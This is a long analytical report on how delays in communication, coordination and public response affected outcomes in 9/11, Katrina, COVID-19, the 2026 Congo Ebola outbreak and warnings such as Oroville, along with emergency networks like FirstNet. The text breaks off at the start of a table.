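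At 8:54, someone in the North Tower pressed the first of two buttons, which let portable radios reach each other through the repeater. Nobody pressed the second, so the handset at the lobby desk could not transmit. When chiefs tested the system at 9:05, the chief at the desk apparently could not hear a colleague's portable radio either, perhaps because someone had turned the volume down. The chiefs decided not to use the repeater. A few firefighters in the South Tower did use its channel, and it worked well for the first 15 minutes. Since the repeater was at least partly working, the trouble in the North Tower came mainly from confusing controls and a lack of practice with them.

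Police helicopters had a much better view of the fires than the chiefs in the lobbies. No pilot predicted a collapse before the South Tower fell, though one warned at 9:51 that large pieces were hanging from the building. At 10:04 a helicopter crew reported that the top 15 floors of the North Tower were glowing red and might collapse. Four minutes later a pilot said he did not think the tower would last much longer. Fire chiefs got none of these reports in the 20 minutes that remained before the North Tower fell. The fire department had a van that could receive the helicopters' channel, but it was being repaired.

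The fire department also failed to pass on reports from its own units. One of its boats on the Hudson immediately reported the South Tower's collapse over the Manhattan dispatch channel. Nobody at the site heard the message, because the collapse had forced the fire commanders to abandon their posts. Many chiefs did not learn that the tower had fallen until at least half an hour later.

Within a minute of the South Tower's collapse, a chief leaving the North Tower lobby ordered everyone out without knowing what had happened. Some crews missed the order because their radios did not pick it up or because too many people were talking on the channel. Others were on the South Tower's channel, and some off-duty firefighters had no radios. KNKX (2005), citing newly released interviews, reported that Paul Bessler of Engine 1 clearly heard "imminent collapse", while Thomas Piambino, in the same tower,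 heard nothing and left on intuition. In Fire Engineering's *North Tower Command*, one commander recalls that he and a colleague kept repeating the order as they walked away, unsure whether everyone had heard it.

Most of the fire department's evacuation orders did not mention that the South Tower had fallen. The police order did, and both police rescue teams in the North Tower heard it clearly. Police radios were stronger, far fewer people shared the channel, and everyone was tuned to the right one. On their way down, the police teams told firefighters to leave, but some did not respond. One firefighter later said he was not going to take an evacuation order from a cop that morning.

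### How far the radios were to blame

The 9/11 Commission found that at most 32 of the fire companies sent to the North Tower were inside it, and that at least 24 of those got the evacuation order, by radio or from other responders. Many of their members still died because they stopped to help civilians, tried to regroup or did not realise how urgently they needed to leave. The commission concluded that the technical failure of the radios contributed to the many firefighter deaths in that tower but was "not the primary cause".

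NIST's *How 9/11 Changed Me and First Responder Communications* goes further, describing different departments' inability to communicate by radio as a factor in the failure to evacuate all 343. That seems too broad, because some of them died when the South Tower fell, and no fire chief at the site had thought a total collapse possible. A paramedic told the head of the fire department that an engineer thought both towers were in danger only about two minutes before it fell, so even with perfect radios, chiefs would have had only that long to pass on the warning.

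Several serious failures had little to do with radio equipment. By 8:57 fire chiefs had ordered the evacuation of both towers, but nobody told the 911 operators, and for the next hour they often advised callers to stay where they were. At 9:37 a man on the 106th floor of the South Tower told 911 that a floor in the nineties was collapsing. Fifteen minutes later, a dispatcher told police officers that "the 106th floor is crumbling". The message had passed through two people, who delayed it and got the floor wrong.

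The city also had no working joint command. A directive issued that July put one agency in charge of each type of emergency, but police and fire commanders ran separate posts and each department considered itself independent. CBS News reported that the commission blamed the unclear lines of authority partly on a "longstanding rivalry" between the departments. The commission thought there were too many variables to say how many people died because of this. It was sure that the poor coordination had not harmed the evacuation of civilians, but it also wrote that leaving 911 operators uninformed may have harmed people high in the South Tower, where one staircase was still passable for a while. These two findings are consistent only if the first excludes the 911 system.

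The response to the attack on the Pentagon that morning is a rough comparison. Radio channels there were also overloaded at first, and mobile phones were little use. But the local fire department took command within four minutes, and the neighbouring services had trained together under the Incident Command System. At 9:55 the commander ordered people away from the damaged section, which partly collapsed two minutes later without injuring any responders. The commander had an easier task because the site was one low building in full view of the command post. Still, the order reached people despite poor communications, and they already knew whose orders to follow.

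### Katrina: when the network itself is gone

Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of the network in 2005, knocking out more than 3 million phone lines and 38 emergency call centres, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Radios built to a shared standard would also have been useless without masts and power. Backup generators, satellite links and portable masts help more in these conditions, although a shared standard makes it easier for outside teams to connect to a temporary mast.

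*A Failure of Initiative* describes a complete breakdown in communications that paralysed command. Military commanders relied on television for information instead. Lieutenant General Steven Blum, who led the National Guard Bureau, told the House committee that commanders had sent far more forces than necessary to some places because broadcasters kept repeating the same footage, which made it look as if nothing had improved.

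Other delays would have occurred even if every mast had stayed up. Reports passed through a maze of operations centres and were out of date when they arrived. Summaries listed the total quantity of relief supplies but not when or to whom they would be delivered, and the committee found that apparently nobody asked for those details.

### FirstNet

In 2012 Congress created the First Responder Network Authority in response to recommendations made after the 2001 attacks. In 2017 AT&T won a 25-year contract to build and run the authority's mobile phone and data network, FirstNet. Most police and fire crews still use ordinary radios for urgent voice messages.

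Commercial phone networks slow down or fail when everyone in a disaster area calls at once. FirstNet deals with this through priority, which puts responders ahead of the public in the queue, and pre-emption, which removes other users to make room:

1. The SIM card identifies the user as a responder.
2. If the nearest mast has room, it connects the call in the normal way.
3. If the mast is full, the network moves or cuts off an ordinary customer's connection, but not a 911 call.
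4. If responders themselves are crowding the mast, a supervisor can temporarily raise some of them above others.

AT&T could receive up to $6.5 billion from federal spectrum sales to build the network, which it finished in 2023, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Staff Hoping for FirstNet Reauthorization This Year* (2026). Agencies' subscription fees now fund the network. AT&T is due to pay the Authority $18 billion from those fees over the life of the contract, an average of $720 million a year, and much of that will go back into the network. In March 2026, AT&T agreed to provide another $2 billion, half of it by reducing its own fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Passes FirstNet Reauthorization Bill* (2026).

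By 2025 AT&T claimed about 7 million connections from some 30,000 agencies, and coverage of more than 99 per cent of the population. Population coverage is a generous measure for a service that also has to work at wildfires in places where few people live. In September 2026 the Authority's board cleared orders for 220 more cell sites (Neenan, 2026, *FirstNet Authority Board Clears Orders for 220 New Cell Sites*).

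Having priority on a network doesn't help when the whole network fails. On 22 February 2024 an error during routine work on AT&T's network cut off its customers across the country, including FirstNet users. The FCC found that AT&T restored FirstNet first, after a little over two hours, but took about three hours to tell FirstNet customers about the outage.

The Commerce Department's inspector general found that FirstNet was not sufficiently available during the 2023 Maui fires. But few local responders had subscribed, and the island's fire chief said his department was not using FirstNet devices at the time (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Deadline looms for post-9/11 FirstNet reauthorization*).

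The Authority's mandate expires on 22 February 2027. In April 2026 the House passed a bill to extend it to September 2037. The bill would also require the Authority to get approval for most of its actions from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency it belongs to. The Authority could still deploy equipment in an emergency without approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Committee Clears FirstNet Reauthorization Bill* (2026).

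Supporters of closer oversight cite the inspector general's findings that the Authority retaliated against whistleblowers and was lax in enforcing AT&T's contract. The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police organisation, wants decisions to stay with the Authority's board, which must include people with public safety experience. The board's acting chair, Michael Adkinson, told the House that many of the problems arose because it was unclear whether the executive director answered to the board or to NTIA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Lawmakers Appear Supportive of Draft FirstNet Reauthorization Bill* (2026).

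By 12 November the Senate had neither taken up the House bill nor introduced its own, Mollenkamp reported. On 1 December Representative Buddy Carter, speaking about a different bill, said the session had 10 legislative days left (Neenan, 2026, *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill*). If this Congress runs out of time, the next one will have about seven weeks to start again before the mandate expires. AT&T owns the network, so phones probably won't stop working that day, but users and lawmakers broadly agree that expiry would be disruptive.

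### Britain's Emergency Services Network

Britain attempted the harder task of replacing Airwave, the dedicated radio network that its police, fire and ambulance services already shared. In 2015 the Home Office hired the mobile company EE and the radio manufacturer Motorola to provide the new Emergency Services Network, which would carry urgent voice calls as well as data over EE's masts. Responders would get priority, much as they do on FirstNet.

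The Home Office planned to close Airwave in 2019. By 2023 it had spent about £2 billion on a replacement and did not expect to finish before 2029, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress with delivering the Emergency Services Network* (2023). Motorola was working on the replacement but had a conflict of interest, because it had bought Airwave in 2016 and earned money from it for as long as the replacement was late. Motorola left the project, and IBM later took over its part.

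The emergency services can't safely give up Airwave until its replacement works at least as well in tunnels, in remote valleys and in the air. The United States avoided that problem by keeping the old radios, although agencies have to pay for both systems. Britain's delay has been expensive and has held back better data services, but crews still have a shared voice network, as they did at Manchester.

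### Does shared equipment shorten a response?

Counts of masts and subscribers measure how widely shared equipment has spread, but wider use may not bring help any sooner. Because agencies joined FirstNet at different times, researchers could compare the change in response times at agencies that joined with the change at similar agencies that had not yet joined. However, most of the calls in that comparison would be routine ones that a single service can handle. For disasters, it is more useful to measure what mattered at Oroville and Altadena, the time a report takes to get from the person who sees the danger to the person who can order action.

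Responders do not always use the radios available to them. At Uvalde in 2022, the school police chief left his radios outside the building. On 13 July 2024, a gunman fired at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and killed a spectator. Congressional investigators found that the Secret Service and local police had separate command posts and radio channels. Local officers warned each other by radio about a man on a roof, but the warning did not reach the agents around Trump before the man fired. Local police had set aside radios for the Secret Service, which never collected them.

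## Pandemics: delay measured in weeks

In a flood or a fire, a delay kills people if they are still in the way when the hazard arrives. In an epidemic, infected people go on infecting others while officials confer, so any delay leaves a larger outbreak to control.

### How delay compounds

If infections double every d days, a delay of t days multiplies them by

2^(t / d)

The table uses two doubling times. The first is roughly that of COVID-19 in much of Europe in March 2020, and the second is closer to that of a large Ebola outbreak.

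| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.02% more infections | 0.003% more |
| 1 hour | 1% more | 0.2% more |
| 1 day | 26% more | 5% more |
| 1 week | 5 times as many | 41% more |
| 30 days | 1,024 times as many | 4.4 times as many |

If control measures work equally well whenever they start, later deaths rise roughly in proportion to the number of people infected when the measures begin. Replacing an hour's meeting with a computer would then prevent at most about 1 per cent of those deaths, or 500 in a wave that would kill 50,000 people. But it would prevent them only if the measures began an hour sooner, and a government that closes schools from Monday morning gains nothing by deciding at 2 pm on Friday instead of 3 pm. Starting measures a week sooner would prevent far more deaths, even if the government decides slowly.

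The formula is least reliable over long periods. Growth slows as people become immune or cautious, and a very small outbreak may die out by chance, so the figure of 1,024 is only illustrative.

### From Wuhan to the rest of the world

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, has the best chronology of the pandemic's start. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the panel at its member states' request. The table counts days from 31 December 2019, when the WHO learned of the outbreak.

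| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 24 December | Wuhan doctors send a sample from a puzzling pneumonia patient to a private laboratory |
| −1 | 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices |
| 0 | 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 3 | 3 January | China gives the WHO details of 44 cases |
| 5 | 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 | 11 January | Scientists make the virus's genome public |
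| 20 | 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that people are infecting each other |
| 22–23 | 22–23 January | The WHO's emergency committee splits; Wuhan locks down |
| 30 | 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| 71 | 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

News of the outbreak reached the WHO within about a day of the notices to hospitals. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about press reports, the WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin from Wuhan, and a system that scans public sources picked up a machine translation of a Chinese news story on a disease-alert website. The panel wants surveillance systems to use machine learning and pass on signals almost instantly, but here that could have saved only a day.

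The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome of the virus by 2 January, but no genome sequence was public until nine days later.

The WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding on its member states. The director-general decides after considering advice from a committee of experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree, and it did not recommend a declaration until the following week. The panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria at the first meeting. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow about sixfold in the eight days between that meeting and the declaration.

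An earlier declaration probably wouldn't have prevented much of that growth, because most governments did little after the real one. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". At the time of the declaration, there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. By 11 March there were 118,000 in 114 countries, including China. The committee's disagreement took up 8 of the 71 days in the table (11 per cent), while 41 (58 per cent) came after the declaration.

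### The American test kits

The United States lost part of February 2020 because it could not test enough people for COVID-19. On 4 February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a test designed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which sent kits to state and local laboratories. Many laboratories soon found that one component gave positive results for samples containing no virus. The CDC acknowledged the problem publicly on 12 February, but did not tell laboratories until 26 February that they could leave out the component. Until then, most had to send their samples to the CDC in Atlanta.

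Hospital and university laboratories could have helped. In normal times the FDA let certified laboratories use tests they had developed themselves, but once the government declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to apply for authorisation first. On 29 February it let them start testing while they prepared their applications.

The faulty component was a technical failure, but the rest of the delay arose because laboratories that could have tested people were waiting for permission. In the 17 days from the CDC's announcement to the FDA's change of policy, infections that double every three days would increase about 50-fold. Testing alone would not have stopped that growth, but it would have shown officials where the virus was. South Korea approved a commercial test on 4 February, after meeting manufacturers in late January.

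### Britain's first lockdown

Britain's government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) described the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". The inquiry also called February 2020 a lost month. According to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), it found that Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month, and that work slowed during the school half-term holiday.

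The inquiry concluded that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July, a reduction of 48 per cent (Tanner, 2025, *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*). This closely matches the estimate from a 2021 model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, though the plausible range was 15,900 to 38,400.

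If infections had kept doubling every three days, a week's delay would have multiplied deaths by five, so locking down a week earlier would have prevented 80 per cent of them. The estimated 48 per cent cut implies a doubling time of about seven days, so it seems to allow for much slower growth in the last week before lockdown, when many people were already staying at home.

Critics think people's own caution made an even larger difference. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded in 2021 that fatal infections were already falling before the lockdown began. He also found that fatal infections in Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, began to fall only a day or two later. If he is right, an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives than the inquiry estimated. His result depends on assumptions about how long people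 take to die after infection, which are uncertain too. The inquiry's estimate also covers only the first wave, and some people who escaped infection that spring might have died the following winter.

The inquiry also found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*). This is somewhat at odds with Knock's model, in which only the lockdown consistently made infections fall. Milder measures in February would probably have given the government more time, but to avoid a lockdown it would have had to use that time to build up testing and contact tracing.

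### When officials choose to wait

Johnson's government had both information and authority, so better coordination alone would not have ended its delay. According to the Independent Panel, most countries did so little in February because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting to see what happened seemed to have fewer downsides than acting. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned on 9 March that people might tire of restrictions that began too early.

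British officials also misjudged how much time they had. On 16 March the government's scientific advisers thought cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later, they estimated that the number of intensive-care patients was doubling every three to four days. Over two weeks, cases increase fivefold if they double every six days and 25-fold if they double every three. A better estimate would have been more useful than a faster decision, even if it had taken an extra hour to calculate.

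The WHO had earlier hesitated over Ebola in West Africa. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) recounts that the outbreak began in December 2013 but nobody identified it until March 2014. The WHO declared an international emergency only on 8 August, more than four months later, when about 960 people had died. The death toll eventually passed 11,000. Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 showed that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in June 2014 but worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies.

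Officials have some reason to fear overreacting. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. But waiting for proof is more dangerous than it looks, because the outbreak may be five times larger by the time officials have it.

Coordination still mattered once governments decided to act. The panel compared 28 countries and found that responses worked best where it was clear who could decide and where different levels of government worked together. It chose those countries partly because their death rates were very low or very high, so its reviewers knew the outcomes in advance. Shortages slowed even willing governments. In early February, the WHO warned that masks and protective suits would be delayed by four to six months.

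### The 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target gives health officials a common way to time outbreaks. They should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detecting it, and complete seven early actions within seven days of that:

1. Send out or start an investigation.
2. Analyse who is falling ill and assess the risk.
3. Confirm the cause in a laboratory.
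4. Begin proper treatment and infection control in health facilities.
5. Begin countermeasures in the community.
6. Inform and involve the public.
7. Set up a way to coordinate the response.

Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

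| Stage | Median | Range | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 days | 0–157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 0 days | 0–24 days | 71% |
| All early actions | 8 days | 0–72 days | 49% |
| All three stages | | | 27% |

Officials in the five countries also listed 129 causes of delay, which the study sorts into 26 categories. The next table combines those categories into broader groups, though some could reasonably go in a different group.

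| Cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of money, staff, equipment or medicines | 27 | 21% |
| Patients, communities or health workers not recognising or reporting the illness | 24 | 19% |
| Poor coordination, including failure to tell the right authority | 23 | 18% |
| Laboratory tests and samples | 21 | 16% |
| Everything else, such as remoteness, war and competing emergencies | 34 | 26% |

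Coordination accounts for about a third of the problems with notification (11 of 32), but only 3 of the 41 problems with detection. Notification was the quickest stage, usually taking less than a day, so in these outbreaks coordination problems were most common in the stage with the least time to save. But these counts don't measure how many days of delay each problem caused. The countries also chose the events and assessed themselves, so the figures may not represent outbreaks in general.

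More recent data from Thailand show a similar pattern. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events from 2024 and 2025. Patients and communities were the largest source of delay, mainly because people waited before seeking care. Coordination problems came second and were about half as common. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* reports that Cambodia met all three targets in 48 per cent of 58 events between 2023 and mid-2025. It met the detection target least often, in 62 per cent of events.

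The response stage seems easier to speed up. Bochner and colleagues cite a Nigerian study in which a prearranged fund for early investigations cut the median response time from six days to two.

### What the new rules change

Countries amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The United States rejected them and has since left the WHO. The amended rules add a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, for a disease that is spreading widely or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. In 2020 the rules did not mention pandemics, and many governments waited for the WHO to call COVID-19 a pandemic. Each country must now also name an authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules, but the WHO still can't order a country to act.

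The WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it has no legal force yet. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries fear they would then hand over their data with no guarantee of vaccines in return. In November 2026, negotiators aimed to finish the annex in time for the WHO's annual assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

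### Ebola in Congo, 2026

The first major test of the amended regulations came in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 15 May 2026, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola, in the north-eastern province of Ituri. Two days later the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency, but not a pandemic emergency. He was the first director-general to declare an international emergency before convening the expert committee, according to Anderson (2026), in *WHO*. He consulted the affected countries before the declaration, and the committee agreed with him when it met on 19 May.

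The formal alarm therefore took two days, compared with more than four months in 2014. But genetic sequencing later indicated that the outbreak had begun in February, 11 to 15 weeks before the laboratory confirmed it. Health officials began to suspect Ebola in mid-April, according to WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). By these dates, 60 to 70 per cent of the 11 to 15 weeks passed before officials suspected Ebola.

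Part of the reason for the delay is that early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid. Some residents also thought the deaths had a mystical cause, and war had driven health workers from their posts. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said the WHO had been a little late. Tedros replied that the WHO supports countries' surveillance but doesn't replace it. Oxfam blamed cuts in foreign aid for weakening that surveillance, but Tedros declined to attribute the delay to funding alone.

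Testing took up most of the next month. On 30 April the laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tested the first samples on a machine that could not detect Bundibugyo, and the results were negative. The laboratory set the samples aside instead of sending them to Kinshasa, according to a Reuters report summarised by The Insider (2026). allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* reports that samples collected on 3 and 7 May took 11 and 7 days to reach Kinshasa. Some arrived too warm and in quantities too small for full testing.

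*Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Nuzzo, 2026) argues that the tools to identify the virus existed but there was no system for using them in time. This was partly a coordination failure, because one laboratory had the samples and another had the right test. If Bunia had sent its samples on 30 April and they had travelled no faster than the later ones, they would have reached Kinshasa between 7 and 11 May, three to seven days before the later ones did. A machine in Bunia that could detect the virus could have saved about two weeks.

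Confirmed cases in Congo rose from 125 on 27 May to 5,021 on 16 August, doubling about every 15 days, although wider testing explains some of the rise. At that rate, starting the response three to seven days earlier would have meant 13 to 28 per cent fewer infections on any later date, provided the response had worked equally well. That is many people, but a small part of the infections that an alert in February or March could have prevented.

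By 17 November there were more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026). Uganda, whose first cases came from Congo, detected the same virus early. By late May its health workers were following 436 contacts of nine confirmed patients. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reported in August that Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. In Congo that month, 60 to 70 per cent of new patients were people nobody had been monitoring.

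## Why people who receive a warning do not leave at once

In most of the earlier cases, much of the available time had passed before the public heard anything. Even after receiving a warning, few people act on it immediately. In the survey of households below Oroville Dam, more than 90% of people who received a warning said they then contacted others to find out more.

### From hearing to leaving

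In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed more than 200 studies and concluded that people usually go through a series of stages before they act. The order can vary, and some people skip stages. The table applies the stages to a flood warning, and the checks in its last column are illustrations.

| Stage | What can hold it up | How a person might check |
|---|---|---|
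| Hear | The siren is out of range, or the television is on but nobody is listening | Asks a neighbour what the noise is |
| Understand | One person imagines a wall of water, another ankle-deep runoff | Looks for a map or a forecast depth |
| Believe | The street outside looks normal | Turns on the news |
| Take personally | "It can't happen to me" | Sees whether the people opposite are packing |
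| Decide | There is nowhere obvious to go | Phones a relative with a spare room |
| Act | A pet is missing, or a child is at school | Phones the school |

The checking in the last column is called milling. It can happen at any stage, and each new message may start the sequence again. Mileti and Sorensen call it the main reason phone lines become busy after a public warning. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) adds that people mill whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. People also need time to gather their family and pack, and better information can't remove that need.

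Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry describe the same behaviour in their protective action decision model, which they revised in 2012. The model starts with three kinds of evidence: warnings, signs in the environment such as smoke, and what other people are doing. People who notice and understand this evidence form a view of the threat, the possible responses, and whether those giving advice are competent and honest. They then have to decide whether the threat is real, whether they need to act, what their options are, which is best, and whether to act now. If they can't answer one of these questions, they look for more information when there seems to be time. So people who are convinced of the danger can still stay at home if the warning doesn't include a destination.

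Researchers regard milling as reasonable because, as Mileti and Sorensen point out, in most cases more of the people who can hear a warning are safe than at risk. They call people's responses "typically rational" and list public panic among the myths about warnings. Leaving can cost a day's pay and a hotel bill, while a phone call costs almost nothing. A person can react to a siren in a second or two but may spend an hour deciding what it means, so slow reflexes don't explain the delay.

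Checking can also expose a false alarm. After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, most people turned to social media or major news outlets to verify it, according to Science Focus' *Missile threat?*. If the missile had been real, checking would have used up some of the few minutes they had to find shelter.

### What households did below Oroville Dam

In October 2017, eight months after the evacuation, Sorensen and Mileti sent questionnaires to 2,500 addresses in Butte County, near the dam, and another 2,500 downstream in Sutter and Yuba counties. They received 435 and 400 replies (17.4 and 16.0 per cent). White and better-educated residents were more likely to answer. In the Butte County sample, only 10 per cent of people aged 25 or over had not finished high school, compared with 34.5 per cent of the population.

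The study gives margins of error of 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points, but the standard formula gives 4.7 and 4.9 for samples of this size. Neither pair accounts for differences between people who replied and people who didn't.

| | Butte | Sutter and Yuba |
|---|---|---|
| Received a warning | 86% | 89% |
| Of those warned: contacted others for more information | 91% | 93% |
| Of those warned: packed | 68% | 75% |
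| Of those warned: secured their home | 47% | 59% |
| Of those warned: reunited with family | 38% | 35% |
| Evacuated | 67% | 68% |
| Evacuated, leaving out people who stayed because they thought they were outside the danger area | 83% | 75% |

Residents of Butte County had about an hour before the expected flood and those downstream had several, but both groups did much the same things before leaving. Among those who stayed in Butte County, 45 per cent said their home was not in a low-lying area, and many were probably right. None of the respondents in the far eastern parts of Oroville and Palermo evacuated, most likely because their homes were on higher ground, and for them checking led to a sound decision to ignore the order.

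The survey also asked how people first heard. Sorensen and Mileti grouped the answers into three types:

- Informal: calls, texts and visits from other people (37 per cent of first warnings in Butte County).
- Modern: recorded calls, official texts, email, websites and social media (34 per cent).
- Traditional: television, radio, loudspeakers, sirens and officials at the door (29 per cent).

In Butte County, informal warnings spread fastest, modern channels were slightly slower, and traditional ones were slowest. Downstream, all three spread warnings at about the same speed for most of the day. Social media provided only about 3 per cent of first warnings in either area. Sorensen and Mileti concluded that modern technology had not spread the warning as quickly as some researchers and emergency managers expected.

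This is rather weak evidence that phone alerts are slow. Just over half of the Butte County sample said they had been warned before the sheriff's first message at 4:21 pm. Those warnings could not have been the sheriff's order, so many of these people were probably remembering news reports or calls from relatives. The dam had been in the news for five days. Some people also rounded their answers, and about a fifth gave the time as exactly 4:00 or 4:15. Sorensen and Mileti caution that phone alerts might do better in a large city, or when danger appears suddenly.

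The curve fitted to the Butte County data implies that half of those who were warned and left that Sunday had set off within about 29 minutes of their first warning. That figure includes the 32 per cent who said they had left before receiving any evacuation message. Without them, the median was about 43 minutes, close to the 46-minute median on the faster of the two planning curves for ordinary American towns. The fitted curve matches the data well only in the middle.

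### Can a better message shorten the checking?

When the United States began sending Wireless Emergency Alerts to mobile phones in 2012, each was limited to 90 characters, about 15 words. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) tested whether longer messages would work better. The researchers ran eight experiments in 2013 with 2,012 online volunteers, who earned points towards rewards, and 155 people in a laboratory. Participants read invented warnings about a tsunami, a gunman or a radiological emergency. The researchers measured how well participants understood the warning, how much they believed it, whether they thought it applied to them, and how much they would check before acting.

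The messages were 90, 140 or 1,380 characters long, and the longest worked best. Information about the hazard and what to do mattered more than information about the location, time or source. People's existing ideas about a hazard might not fit the emergency they faced, and short messages did less to correct those ideas.

*Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018), by the same six researchers, reports that longer messages made people less inclined to search for and confirm information. *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (Sutton, Vos and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate online experiment in which 401 people each read one of four randomly assigned tsunami warnings. Compared with the short warning, the longer and more specific ones improved understanding and made people readier to decide what to do, but also caused more fear.

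However, these experiments measured what people said they would do. Wood and colleagues infer that less checking would mean less delay, but participants in an online experiment don't have to look for a pet or decide whether to wait for a spouse. Volunteers who have agreed to read a warning may also read it more carefully than people who can smell smoke. A 1,380-character message is about 230 words and takes about a minute to read. Reading it would save time if it replaced ten minutes of phone calls, but the experiments can't show that it does.

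Bean and colleagues also surveyed people by telephone about alerts they had received during the 2013 floods in Boulder, Colorado. More than a quarter of those who received a phone alert did not think it was meant for them. About a third of the population had been checking local media before the first alert, and almost half were doing so within 15 minutes of it. People whose message included a web link started checking the media and avoiding flooded areas sooner. The link may have sped up their checking without removing the need for it. But people were not assigned to messages at random, so those who received a link may have differed in other ways.

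In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission ordered the limit raised from 90 to 360 characters, which newer phone networks have supported since late 2019. The new limit is still only about a quarter of the length of the longest message in the experiments, so we can't tell from them how much the change should help.

Erica Kuligowski and colleagues (2023) analysed phone alerts sent during wildfires. According to the 2024 editorial *The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti*, they found that shorter alerts were less complete and that jurisdictions used different words to tell people to leave. These findings show that the character limit affects what officials write, but they don't show whether it affects how soon residents leave.

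The message people prefer may not be the one that works best. The same editorial describes an experiment with earthquake alerts in which participants preferred a version with a map, but a version with a more detailed written description of the location produced better results. Bean and colleagues had found that a map helped if it marked the reader's own position but had a harmful effect if it didn't.

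### Does more warning time save more lives?

If people need time to check, giving them more warning should save lives, at least up to a point. Tornadoes are a good test because they are common and the National Weather Service records the lead time, which is how long before a tornado it issued a warning. In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2002. Warnings reduced injuries by more than 40 per cent at some lead times. Deaths also fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but tornadoes with longer lead times killed more people than tornadoes with no warning.

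Longer warnings probably didn't cause those extra deaths. The result depended on five deadly tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter did not consider it robust. Large, long-lasting tornadoes are easier to warn about early and also kill more people, and statistical adjustments may not fully separate the effect of a longer warning from the effect of the tornado itself.

A limit to the benefit of longer lead times would still make sense. If a family takes 10 minutes to check a warning and 2 minutes to get into the basement, increasing their lead time from 5 minutes to 15 could save them, but increasing it from 15 to 30 would not help them further. A family in a mobile home that has to drive to a shelter might need all 30 minutes.

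The tornado that killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011 shows how people can use up even a fairly long warning time by checking whether the threat is real. The National Weather Service issued its warning 17 minutes before the tornado touched down. Its assessment found that most of the residents interviewed did not take shelter at the first siren, but waited until they had confirmed the threat through another source or by looking at the sky.

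More warning time may also change what people choose to do. In *A Preliminary Look at the Social Perspective of Warn-on-Forecast* (2011), Stephanie Hoekstra and colleagues surveyed visitors to the National Weather Center in Oklahoma, who wanted about 34 minutes of warning on average. When asked about an hour of warning, fewer people said they would take shelter and more said they would flee. These were again only stated intentions, but during the El Reno tornado of May 2013, so many people around Oklahoma City tried to drive away that they jammed roads in the storm's path.

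### How much would an instant order save?

The next table starts with the 141 minutes that passed before the sheriff's message at Oroville and adds the time taken by someone in Butte County who left after the official warning. It assumes that the message took 30 minutes to reach them, and uses the 43-minute delay calculated above. Sorensen and Mileti give a median "evacuation time" of 90 minutes. They don't define the term, but it probably means the journey.

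| Step | Minutes | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
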